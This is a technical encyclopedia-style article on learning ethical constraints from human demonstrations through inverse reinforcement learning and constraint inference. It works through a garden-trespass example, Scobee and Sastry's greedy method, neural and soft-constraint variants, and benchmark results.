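# Learning individual ethical constraints from behaviour and combining them into a group policy

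## Decision processes, demonstrations and ethical constraints

Learning ethical constraints from behaviour is a problem in machine learning and machine ethics. An algorithm takes records of what people did in some setting, along with a model of that setting, and infers the limits those people seem to observe, such as places they will not go, actions they will not take, and harms to others that they accept only for a good enough reason. The usual tool is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which uses observed behaviour to infer a reward function, a numerical statement of what someone wants. A second problem arises when the records come from several people, who may not observe the same limits. A delivery robot or a car that serves all of them still needs a single policy, or rule for how to act.

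Agents learn ethical constraints from behaviour mostly because nobody has a full list to give them. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, trace such constraints to regulations, business guidelines, laws, ethical principles, social norms and moral values. They consider an agent that can observe members of a society but has no access to the rules behind their behaviour. They also point out that people may be good at demonstrating what not to do without being very good at the task itself. The behaviour the agent observes comes from people with different preferences. In an example from Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, drivers in a city range from aggressive to cautious, and some want the shortest trip while others prefer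 the scenic one, but the same speed limits and lane boundaries apply to all of them.

Suppose three routes lead from a person's door to a destination. One cuts through a private garden and takes two minutes, one follows the pavement and takes three, and one goes the long way round and takes four. The task reward, which measures success at the task but not ethical conduct, is −1 per minute, so the routes have total rewards of −2, −3 and −4. The person always takes the pavement, even though the garden route is faster. The natural explanation is that they think it wrong to cut across someone else's garden, but someone avoiding the garden because of hay fever would take the same route.

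### The vocabulary of decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choice using a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $R(s,a)$ for each step, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a distribution $P_0$ over starting states. In the walking example, the states are places, the actions are steps, and every transition is certain. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An ethically relevant past event, such as the owner giving permission yesterday, can therefore make a difference only if the state includes it.

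A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Together with the transitions it fixes how likely each trajectory is, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) set out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*:

$$p(\tau) = P_0(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

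The probability of a trajectory is the chance of its starting state, times the chance of each choice, times the chance of what followed each choice. Only the $\pi$ factors depend on the person, since the environment determines the starting state and how it responds to each choice.

The discounted return of a trajectory adds up its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G(\tau)]$$

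The example keeps $\gamma = 1$, so returns are plain sums of rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the garden route would have a return of −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$, and an optimal policy maximizes it.

Rewards over thousands of states are unwieldy, so most methods describe each step by a short list of features $\phi(s,a)$ and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $R(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. Two features will do for the walker: minutes spent, and entries into the garden. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of these features, and an average over $m$ recorded trajectories estimates them:

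$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t^{(i)},a_t^{(i)})$$

Someone who takes the garden half the time and the pavement the other half has feature expectations of 2.5 minutes and 0.5 garden entries per walk. Because the reward is linear in the features, the expected return is $J(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so two people with the same feature expectations have the same expected return, whatever the weights are.

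The occupancy measure carries more detail. It gives, for every state and action, how often in expectation the policy visits that pair, again with discounting:

$$\rho^\pi(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi), \qquad J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\rho^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, value this form because it splits expected return into two steps. The step from policy to occupancy measure does not depend on the reward, and the step from occupancy measure to return is linear. Some authors multiply $\rho$ by $1-\gamma$, which makes it a probability distribution when the horizon is infinite. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) do so in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, and note that a limit on expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure but not in the policy.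 The constraint "Enter the garden on at most one walk in ten" is then a simple inequality, which makes optimising under it much easier.

### Inferring a reward, and why the answer is not unique

Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward. IRL instead starts with an MDP without a reward and trajectories from a demonstrator (the person or simulated agent under observation, called the "expert" in many papers), and looks for a reward that would explain those trajectories. Ng and Russell posed the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and identified its main difficulty, which they called degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards fits the same behaviour.

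The simplest case is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then earns zero and is therefore optimal, so the zero reward fits the pavement walker as well as it fits someone who walks in circles. Scale is also ambiguous, because multiplying all the rewards by any positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed, meaning here that it has no unique solution.

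Potential shaping, a subtler change, adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each step, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Along a trajectory, the discounted additions cancel except for a term that depends only on where the trajectory starts and ends. For instance, if $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi$ is 5 in the garden and 0 elsewhere, the new reward adds 5 for stepping into the garden and subtracts 5 for stepping out, but leads to exactly the same walks as before. A reward recovered from the behaviour of someone who has never trespassed can therefore include a large bonus for trespassing, so it is unsafe to infer a moral attitude from the reward at a single state.

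The ambiguity hardly matters for copying someone's behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can come close to the expert's performance, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, without ever recovering that reward. Because of the linearity described above, a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations also matches the expert's return. But here the aim is to learn an ethical limit from one person's behaviour and apply it elsewhere, perhaps in another task and perhaps on behalf of other people, and that requires the correct reward. Skalse and Abate also distinguish IRL for imitation from IRL for finding out what a person really wants.

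Constraints introduce a further ambiguity, because different pairs of a reward and a constraint can account for the same demonstrations. The walker who avoids the garden may dislike it, or may like it and think it off limits. Liu and colleagues give this as the reason why constraint inference usually takes the task reward as known and infers only what that reward does not explain. This large assumption is reasonable for a robot whose designers wrote the task reward, but for a pedestrian it means guessing what the pedestrian was trying to do.

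### The maximum entropy model

The most widely used way to break the tie comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many distributions over paths reproduce the feature counts seen in the data. They choose the one with the highest entropy, that is, the one that commits itself to nothing the data do not require. In a deterministic MDP this leads to a simple formula:

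$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{e^{R_w(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{R_w(\tau')}$$

Here $R_w(\tau)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\tau$ under weights $w$. The partition function $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every possible trajectory, so the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

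For the three routes the exponentials are $e^{-2} = 0.135$, $e^{-3} = 0.050$ and $e^{-4} = 0.018$, so $Z$ is about 0.203. Someone with no constraint therefore takes the garden with probability 0.665, the pavement with 0.245 and the long way with 0.090. Each extra minute divides the probability by about 2.7. Because the model allows for lapses, a single walk along the pavement is weak evidence of a constraint. Ten in a row are much stronger evidence, since their probability under the unconstrained model is below one in a million.

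The scale of the reward now affects the predicted behaviour. Doubling all three rewards changes the probabilities to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, while setting them to zero gives each route a probability of one third, so a zero reward no longer fits all behaviour. However, Skalse and Abate show that rescaling the reward has the same effect as changing how random the model takes the person to be, and one cannot tell from behaviour alone whether someone cares more or just chooses more carefully. This ambiguity is a minor problem for a single person but a serious one when the rewards of several people are added together.

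Assigning probabilities to whole paths also gives different results from assigning them to single actions. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Their model gives each path a probability of one third. A model that assigns probabilities action by action sees two equal options at the first fork, so it gives 50% to the path that branches off alone and 25% to each of the other two. This difference reflects the layout of the paths rather than the person's preferences, so it could mislead anyone who reads a low probability as a sign of disapproval.

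Fitting the model means choosing $w$ to make the observed trajectories as probable as possible. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is a difference of two feature counts:

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w) = \underbrace{\hat\mu}_{\text{observed}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P(\tau \mid w)}[\phi(\tau)]}_{\text{expected under } w}$$

If people enter the garden less often than the model predicts, the weight on gardens falls until the two counts agree. Suppose the task reward is known, the garden weight starts at 0, and one walk in ten crosses the garden. The observed count is 0.1 and the expected count is 0.665, so the gradient starts at −0.565. The weight settles at about −2.88, where the model also predicts one crossing in ten. Now suppose that none of the ten walks crosses the garden. The expected count is positive for any finite weight, so the gradient never reaches zero and the weight drifts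 towards minus infinity. In that limit the penalty becomes a prohibition. Ten walks are too little evidence for an infinite penalty, and in practice regularisation, which penalises large weights, stops the drift.

Summing over every path is infeasible on a city road network because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this with two passes. A backward pass starts from the end states and computes, for each state, the total exponentiated reward of all the paths that can follow. The ratios of these totals give the action probabilities. A forward pass then propagates probability from the start to compute the expected visits to each state, which are enough to compute the gradient. They applied this method to GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles on a road network of more than 300,000 segments. On 7,403 held-out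 trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 72.4% for a model that minimised travel time. This solid but modest improvement is evidence only about prediction, because the drivers' true weights are unknown.

The simple formula needs deterministic transitions. When outcomes are random, it is tempting to multiply $e^{R(\tau)}$ by the transition probabilities and carry on, but Gleave and Toyer explain why this goes wrong: a trajectory with a high enough reward stays likely however lucky it would have to be. Take a safe route worth 0 and a shortcut that pays 5 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise. The shortcut is worth −4 on average, and the patched formula still gives it a probability of about 94%. The remedy is the maximum *causal* entropy model, in which the randomness belongs only to the person's choices and each choice depends only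 on what the person could know at the time:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}, \quad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \quad Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

$V$ is a soft version of the maximum over actions, and $Q$ is the value of an action if the person keeps acting in this slightly random way afterwards. The probability of taking the shortcut is now about 2%. In a deterministic MDP the two models agree, and $V$ at the starting state is $\log Z$, or −1.59 for the three routes. The difference matters for ethics because an observer using the wrong model could mistake ordinary caution for a moral objection to the shortcut.

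*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, for linear rewards, the squared error in the method's estimated weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrated trajectories. Earlier guarantees for the quality of the fit improved only at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Doubling the number of walks should therefore roughly halve the squared error. However, the error measure gives no weight to directions in which the data cannot distinguish one reward from another. More data improve the estimate only of what behaviour can reveal, so additional walks cannot show whether a walker is acting out of respect for the owner or because of hay fever.

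### Four ways to encode an ethical principle

An ethical principle must be expressed mathematically before an algorithm can learn it, and four main forms appear in the literature. The choice of form affects what the algorithm can learn. For example, an algorithm that searches for forbidden places will express any principle it learns as a set of forbidden places.

**Forbidden states or actions.** Here a set $C$ of states, actions or features is out of bounds whatever the reward, which makes it a hard constraint. Shah and colleagues write it as an indicator $\mathbb{I}^C(\tau)$, equal to 1 if the trajectory stays clear of $C$ and 0 if it does not, so that

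$$P(\tau \mid w, C) = \frac{e^{R_w(\tau)}\,\mathbb{I}^C(\tau)}{Z(w,C)}$$

The side constraint is the moral idea that fits here, since it limits how one may pursue any goal rather than adding another goal.

A **penalty** changes the reward to $R(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a)$, where $c$ is a cost and $\lambda$ is its weight. A related method maximizes reward while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit $\epsilon$. Liu and colleagues classify the constraint as hard when $\epsilon$ is the lowest achievable cost and soft when it is higher, since enough good trajectories can then offset a bad one. A penalty fits the moral idea of a trade-off, in which trespass counts against an action but a sufficiently urgent errand can justify it.

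| Route | Task reward | No constraint | Garden forbidden | Penalty of 2 on the garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | −2 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.212 |
| Pavement | −3 | 0.245 | 0.731 | 0.576 |
| Long way | −4 | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0.212 |

A ban and a penalty can produce the same behaviour in one setting and different behaviour in another. Liu and colleagues give the example of a demonstrator who always takes the second-best path, worth 9, instead of the shortest path, worth 10. A ban on the shortest path would explain this, and so would a penalty of 1.5 for taking it. But in a new setting where the second path is worth only 8, an optimal agent with the penalty would take the shortest path, which is still worth 8.5, while an agent with the ban would avoid it. The original demonstrations don't show which of these the demonstrator would have wanted. Skalse and Abate prove a more general negative result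 about rewards: if the transition probabilities differ at all between two settings, none of the standard models of behaviour can guarantee that a reward learned in one yields the right policy in the other.

**Weights on named values.** The reward can be a list with one entry for each value, such as speed, safety or privacy, and a person's value weights set how much each entry counts: $R_w(s,a) = \sum_i w_i R_i(s,a)$. This suits the view that there are many values and that people differ mainly in how they rank them. Weighting is optional, though. Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, mark each transition as promoting a value, demoting it or being irrelevant to it. Their agent finds the policies that do the least harm and, among those, looks for the most good, so it never trades harm against good. In their worked example,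 the policy that does the most good ranks last of three. In their paper, a value can also be a guideline rather than a strict constraint, as when prudence favours driving below the speed limit near a school when classes have just ended.

An **explicit norm** is a rule that forbids or requires something, sometimes only under a condition, such as "do not enter the garden unless the owner has invited you." A plain list of forbidden places can't express conditions or required actions. Norms fit the idea of duty, and they are the form of constraint that people can most easily read and dispute.

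These pairings are loose. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed several dozen papers and found that most did not state their ethical theory, so they had to sort them by a rule of thumb. They counted a paper as deontological (concerned with duties and rules) if it codified norms, even if its agent then maximised a utility function, and as consequentialist by default if it mentioned no rules or norms. A strict deontologist would object to the first classification, with some justification, because a duty that is only one term in a sum can be traded against the others. They also remark that many of the test cases, typically grid worlds with forbidden squares, were hard to see as ethical problems. The same criticism applies to the garden example, because the mathematics of a forbidden square is the same whether it holds somebody's roses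 or a puddle, so the ethical content has to come from outside the formula.

### From demonstrations to a group policy

Getting from recorded demonstrations to a group policy takes several steps. Someone first has to specify the states, the features and, usually, the task reward. An algorithm then infers what each demonstrator rules out, penalises, weighs or follows as a rule. The best-known method for hard constraints adds forbidden states one at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the fit. The results need checking against other explanations, because tastes, habits and mistakes produce much the same behaviour as principles do. If the demonstrators aren't identified, the algorithm also has to group the demonstrations by the kind of person who produced them, often during the inference itself.

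The group policy is built after each person's constraints, weights or rewards have been inferred. One approach merges these into a common standard and plans a policy to meet it. Another draws up candidate policies and holds a vote on them based on each person's inferred preferences. For example, one of the walkers might never cross the garden, another might cross it only in an emergency, and a third might see nothing wrong with crossing it. A robot that runs errands for all three needs a single policy on when to cross.

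## Inferring forbidden states and actions when the task reward is known

An observer who already knows the task reward can predict how a person would act if only the task mattered. To infer a constraint, the observer compares this prediction with what the person did and searches for the prohibition that best explains the difference. Suppose the walker who avoids the garden makes ten trips, seven by the pavement and three the long way round. The unconstrained model predicts that six or seven of those trips would go through the garden, but none did.

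Scobee and Sastry (2019) turned this comparison into an algorithm in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Most later methods extend the algorithm to settings where its assumptions fail, such as those with continuous movement, random outcomes or rules that people sometimes break.

### Maximum likelihood constraint inference

The algorithm starts from a nominal MDP, which contains the states, actions, transitions and task reward but none of the constraints. Each candidate constraint bans a single state, action or feature. If a ban leaves some state with no permitted action, the algorithm also bans the moves that lead there, and it repeats this until no dead ends remain.

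Scobee and Sastry give every candidate the same prior probability, so the most probable constraint is whichever one makes the demonstrations most likely. Under the maximum entropy model, the log-likelihood of $N$ trajectories given a constraint set $C$ is

$$\log P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\tau_i) - N \log Z(C), \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau \text{ allowed by } C} e^{R(\tau)}$$

as long as none of the trajectories violates $C$. If even one does, the likelihood is zero. The first term is the same for every constraint, so the best constraint is the one that shrinks $Z(C)$ most without ruling out anything the person did. A trajectory's share of $Z$ is just its probability, which means that the algorithm is looking for the ban that removes the most probability from the nominal model. A ban that removes a share $p$ leaves $Z$ at $1-p$ times its old value and raises the log-likelihood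 by $-\log(1-p)$ per trajectory.

For the walker, $Z$ starts at 0.2034, and the garden route accounts for 0.665 of the probability. Banning the garden cuts $Z$ to 0.0681 and raises the log-likelihood by 1.094 per trip, or 10.94 over the ten trips. The trips are therefore about 57,000 times more likely with the ban than without it. The algorithm can't ban the pavement or the long way, because the walker used both.

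Larger maps have too many trajectories to list, so the algorithm computes the removed probabilities with the backward pass and a modified forward pass of maximum entropy IRL. The original forward pass gives the average number of visits to each state, but a ban rules out a trajectory whether it visits the state once or three times, so each trajectory should count only once. For each state and time step, the modified pass tracks how much of the probability there has already reached each candidate, and adds only the probability that reaches it for the first time.

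Because one ban may not be enough, the algorithm adds the best one, recomputes the model with that ban in place, and looks for the next. Finding the best combination of bans is NP-hard, and this greedy procedure may not find it. After $i$ rounds, however, its bans remove at least $1 - \left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^i$ of the probability that the best $i$ bans could have removed. This lower bound is three quarters for two bans and never falls below about 63%.

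### When to stop adding bans

Forbidding something that no demonstrator did raises the likelihood or leaves it the same, because the first term of the formula doesn't change and $Z$ can only lose terms. If the algorithm maximized likelihood alone and could choose any set of state-action pairs, it would forbid everything the demonstrators happened not to do.

Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over trajectories is from the observed one. The algorithm stops when the next ban would reduce the divergence by no more than a threshold, which they set at 0.1. The garden ban passes because it reduces the divergence from 1.097 to 0.002. This reduction equals the gain in log-likelihood per trip, 1.094, as it does for any ban, because the observed distribution doesn't change. With a threshold of 0.1, a new ban must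 therefore remove more than $1 - e^{-0.1}$, or about 9.5%, of the probability that the earlier bans have left.

Suppose there is also a fourth route, a five-minute walk through an alley, which the walker never took on the ten trips. With the garden banned, the model gives the alley a probability of 0.090, so banning it too would gain 0.094 per trip. A threshold of 0.1 leaves the alley open, while a threshold of 0.05 forbids it. Someone with no objection to the alley would have a 39% chance of never taking it in ten trips, but less than a one in ten thousand chance of never taking it in a hundred. The threshold is the same for both records, even though never using the alley is much stronger evidence in the longer one that it is forbidden.

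The same thing happened in Scobee and Sastry's first test, on a 9-by-9 grid. Simulated agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, moving one square at a time in any of eight directions, and their reward was the negative of the distance they covered. From 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm correctly recovered all three kinds of constraint, on a feature, an action and states. Lower thresholds produced more false bans, and more demonstrations produced fewer. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the data closely but many of its bans were false, so a good fit is not evidence that the bans are real.

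The algorithm also missed some true constraints. The grid had a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, but an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the record was weak evidence of a ban. For the same reason, the method can't detect a moral rule against something that people have no reason to do in the task.

In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor that Scobee and Sastry divided into one-foot squares. The researchers learned the task reward from walks across the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle, though not every square of it, and made three spurious bans. A lower threshold would have found more of the obstacle but risked more spurious bans. The baseline is the best part of the design because it replaces a guess about what people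 want with recordings made without the constraint. The equivalent for the garden would be a record of people's walks from when it was still a public path.

### Learning a constraint with a neural network

The greedy search needs a finite list of candidates and a full model of the transitions, and a robot with continuous joint angles provides neither. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, whose output between 0 and 1 estimates whether an action is permissible in a state. The product of the outputs over all the steps of a trajectory, $\zeta_\theta(\tau) = \prod_t \zeta_\theta(s_t,a_t)$, measures the trajectory's feasibility and replaces the all-or-nothing indicator in the likelihood.

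Training alternates between two optimisations. The first holds the network fixed and looks for a policy that earns as much as possible while mostly staying within the current estimate of the constraint:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\mathcal{H}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[1 - \zeta_\theta(\tau)] \le \alpha$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy, $\beta$ sets how closely behaviour follows reward, and $\alpha$ is a very small number. It can't be zero, because the network never outputs exactly 1 and no policy would qualify. The second optimisation holds the policy fixed and moves the network's parameters along the gradient of the log-likelihood:

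$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}}\, g(\tau)}_{\text{demonstrations}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g(\tau)]}_{\text{current policy}}, \qquad g(\tau) = \nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)$$

This step raises the feasibility of what the demonstrators did and lowers the feasibility of what the current policy does. If the policy cuts through the garden and the demonstrators never do, the garden's feasibility falls, and the next policy avoids it. Once the policy and the demonstrators behave alike, the two changes cancel.

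A flexible network can forbid whatever is missing from the data even more easily than the greedy search can. Anwar and colleagues therefore subtract a sparsity penalty, $\delta \sum_\tau |1 - \zeta_\theta(\tau)|$, so that marking any trajectory as infeasible lowers the objective. The constant $\delta$ plays the same role as the threshold in the greedy method and must be chosen in advance.

Anwar and colleagues first tested their method on a small racetrack with reward tiles, where an agent given only the reward moved back and forth over one tile instead of driving round the track. They then used two simulated robots, one with 113 state dimensions, that could move backwards more easily than forwards but were not allowed to back past a certain line. In all three cases, their method matched the demonstrator's performance. So did a baseline adapted from adversarial imitation learning, in which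 a network learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's.

The difference appeared when they transferred the learned constraint to two other agents, a simple point robot with a different task and a robot with two disabled legs. Only their method still reached the demonstrator's level. The baselines committed no violations but earned less than an agent without the constraint, which suggests that the constraints they had learned forbade far too much. Transfer is the more important test for ethical constraints, because a method can copy a person in the original setting without learning what the person objects to.

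In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) criticise multiplying step feasibilities on two grounds. A single unfamiliar step can make a whole trajectory seem infeasible, even if every later step is safe. Length has a similar effect, since a thousand steps with a feasibility of 0.99 each have a product of about 0.00004. On the other hand, a doubtful step with a feasibility of 0.5 only halves a trajectory's weight, while each extra unit of reward multiplies it by 2.7, so a high-reward trajectory can keep a high weight despite several doubtful steps.

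Their alternative scores each step separately. The agent receives the task reward in states that resemble the demonstrations and a penalty in other states, so an agent that has strayed can still gain by returning to familiar states. But the method produces a policy without recovering the constraint behind it. This is a serious drawback for a group policy, because there is no constraint to compare or combine with anyone else's.

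### Random transitions and rules with exceptions

When outcomes are partly random, people can break a rule by accident, as when someone who always takes the pavement slips on ice and lands in the flower bed. In an appendix, Scobee and Sastry handle this by assuming that whoever assembled the demonstrations left out the trips that ended in a violation. If an action leads to forbidden ground with probability $p$, a share $p$ of its uses is missing from the record. They therefore remove the forbidden outcomes from the transition model, divide the remaining probabilities by $1-p$, and lower the expected frequency of the action accordingly. If the violations were not filtered out, a single recorded slip into the flower bed is enough to rule out the garden ban.

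Filtering does not handle deliberate exceptions. If the walker crosses the garden on one trip in ten to catch a train, the ban has a likelihood of zero, and the algorithm has to treat the garden as permitted. A soft constraint, either a penalty or a limit on expected cost, can represent such a person's behaviour.

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) infer penalties in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*. They write the reward that explains the behaviour as the known task reward minus a residual, $R^{C} = R^{N} - R^{R}$, and fit the residual with maximum causal entropy IRL, which allows for random transitions. If the walker crosses the garden one time in ten, the penalty is again 2.88. Because the task reward is −1 per minute, this can be read as the walker finding a crossing as bad as nearly three extra minutes of walking.

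To compare their results with hard constraints, Glazier and colleagues converted each penalty into a probability that the step is forbidden, using $1/(1+e^{-(R^R-\sigma)/\sigma})$, where $\sigma$ is a pooled standard deviation of the task rewards and the learned rewards. A step with no penalty gets 0.27, so the values are better read as scores than as probabilities. When they treated every step above 0.6 as forbidden, their method did about as well as Scobee and Sastry's on the same grid, in both divergence and false bans.

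Glazier and colleagues then tested the method on random grids where 10% of actions failed and produced a random move, and it almost never reported a constraint that wasn't there. The penalties it learned for colours and actions also carried over to new layouts, where agents that started with them learned faster and earned more reward. Two features of these tests make the results look better than they are. First, every true penalty was 50, while the penalty for a straight move was 4, so an agent would walk twelve extra squares to avoid a violation. On a 9-by-9 grid, that is nearly a ban. Second, the tests didn't count missed constraints. Glazier and colleagues argue, reasonably, that no method could find a blocked square that no sensible path goes near, but the rate of falsely reported constraints doesn't show how many discoverable ones the method missed.

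Ordinary IRL can also learn the combined reward without separating the penalty from the task reward. Hugessen and colleagues explored this in 2024, according to Liu and colleagues' survey of constraint inference. Training became more stable, but the learned constraint was harder to apply in new settings.

In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) instead infer a limit on the expected total cost. Their example is a rule against using more than 3 units of energy. A hard constraint would apply this limit to every trajectory, while a soft constraint applies it to the average, so some trajectories may use 4 units if others use 2. They argue that hard constraints are inadequate in random environments, where an agent can rarely reduce the chance of a violation to zero.

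A penalty and a limit can fit the same record but predict different behaviour when circumstances change. A penalty of 2.88 and a limit of one crossing per ten trips both fit the walker who crosses the garden one time in ten. If roadworks close the pavement, the only alternative to the garden is the long way. With the penalty, the maximum entropy model predicts that crossings rise to 29% of trips, because the shortcut now saves more time, whereas with the limit they stay at 10%. The penalty suits someone who weighs the trespass against the need for the shortcut, and the limit suits someone who thinks the owner can tolerate only a certain amount of trespassing.

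Gaurav and colleagues' method also alternates between two steps. If $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a policy, $\epsilon$ is the limit and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy, the steps are

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \;\text{ s.t. }\; J_c(\pi) \le \epsilon, \qquad c^* = \arg\max_{c} \min_{\pi \in \Pi} J_c(\pi) \;\text{ s.t. }\; J_c(\pi_E) \le \epsilon$$

The first step finds the best policy under the current cost function and adds it to a collection $\Pi$. The second changes the cost function to make the lowest cost of any policy in $\Pi$ as high as possible, while keeping the demonstrator's cost within the limit. Policies that outperform the demonstrator by breaking the rule thus become infeasible one after another. Gaurav and colleagues prove that the process ends with the demonstrator's behaviour if only one policy achieves the demonstrator's return. The version they run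 replaces the lowest-cost policy with a weighted mixture of all the policies in $\Pi$, so the guarantee no longer holds.

On two grid worlds and two versions of a cart-pole balancing task, Gaurav and colleagues' method learned constraints with a mean squared error between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for Anwar and colleagues' method, which may have needed more tuning. Gaurav and colleagues' method learns only one constraint at a time. They also expect that, if the demonstrators perform poorly, it would infer constraints that make the poor performance optimal, in which case a lack of skill would look like an ethical constraint.

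### Benchmark results

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared four neural methods on the same seven tasks. Five involve simulated robots that must not move past a certain point. The other two involve a car on a German motorway, in traffic taken from real recordings. The car must keep below 40 metres per second in one task and stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles in the other. One method trains a classifier to separate demonstrations from the learner's own trajectories, one is the adversarial baseline, and one is the maximum entropy method of Anwar and colleagues. The fourth, a variational method that Liu and colleagues introduced, learns a probability distribution over each step's feasibility instead of a single value. The table gives the share of 100 test runs in which the resulting policy broke the true constraint.

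| Task | Adversarial | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah robot | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant robot | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker robot | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer robot | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Car, speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Car, distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

No method was best throughout, and an agent could have a low violation rate simply because it made little progress on the task. On the car-distance task, the adversarial method had the fewest violations, but its average reward before any violation was −17.0, compared with 4.6 for the variational method. When Liu and colleagues mixed violations into the demonstrations, every method got worse. The maximum entropy method was the most robust until 80% of the trajectories contained violations. Small random disturbances did little harm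 and sometimes helped by leading to stricter constraints. When the methods had to learn a speed limit and a minimum distance at once, violations stayed about the same but rewards fell sharply.

Nobody knows exactly which rules real motorway drivers follow, so Liu and colleagues chose all these constraints themselves, trained artificial drivers to obey them, and checked whether the methods could recover them. Good scores therefore show that a method can find a rule known to exist, in the behaviour of an agent known to be pursuing the stated reward, but they are not evidence that it can find a person's moral rules.

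The scores are now out of date. With these methods, the learner explores while the constraint is still unknown and may break it many times, and more recent work has concentrated on this practical problem. Offline methods learn from fixed data instead, but the leading one, ICSDICE (2024), needs a second set of trajectories that may include violations. This is an objection to using it for ethical constraints, because someone has to commit any violations in the data.

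Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn a constraint using only demonstrations that satisfy it. They first fit a model of the transitions near the demonstrated trajectories. They then randomly alter the recorded actions, use the model to predict the results, and keep the variants with a higher predicted reward than the original. If the demonstrated trajectory was the best permissible one, any better alternative must break the constraint somewhere, so they train a network to mark these variants as infeasible. The training also uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at the optimum of a constrained problem. These imply that a constraint affects a trajectory only where the trajectory reaches the constraint's boundary, so those parts of a demonstration are especially informative.

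In four two-dimensional mazes, the predicted and true forbidden regions had an average overlap of 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE. The comparison marks the most suspicious 15% of each map as forbidden for every method, so it tests how well a method locates the forbidden region but not how well it estimates the region's size. On five simulated robots, there were 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than with ICSDICE, which had also received 200,000 steps of additional data. For one ant robot, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 steps in an episode of 1,000. These violation figures count steps, so they aren't comparable with the 2022 percentages.

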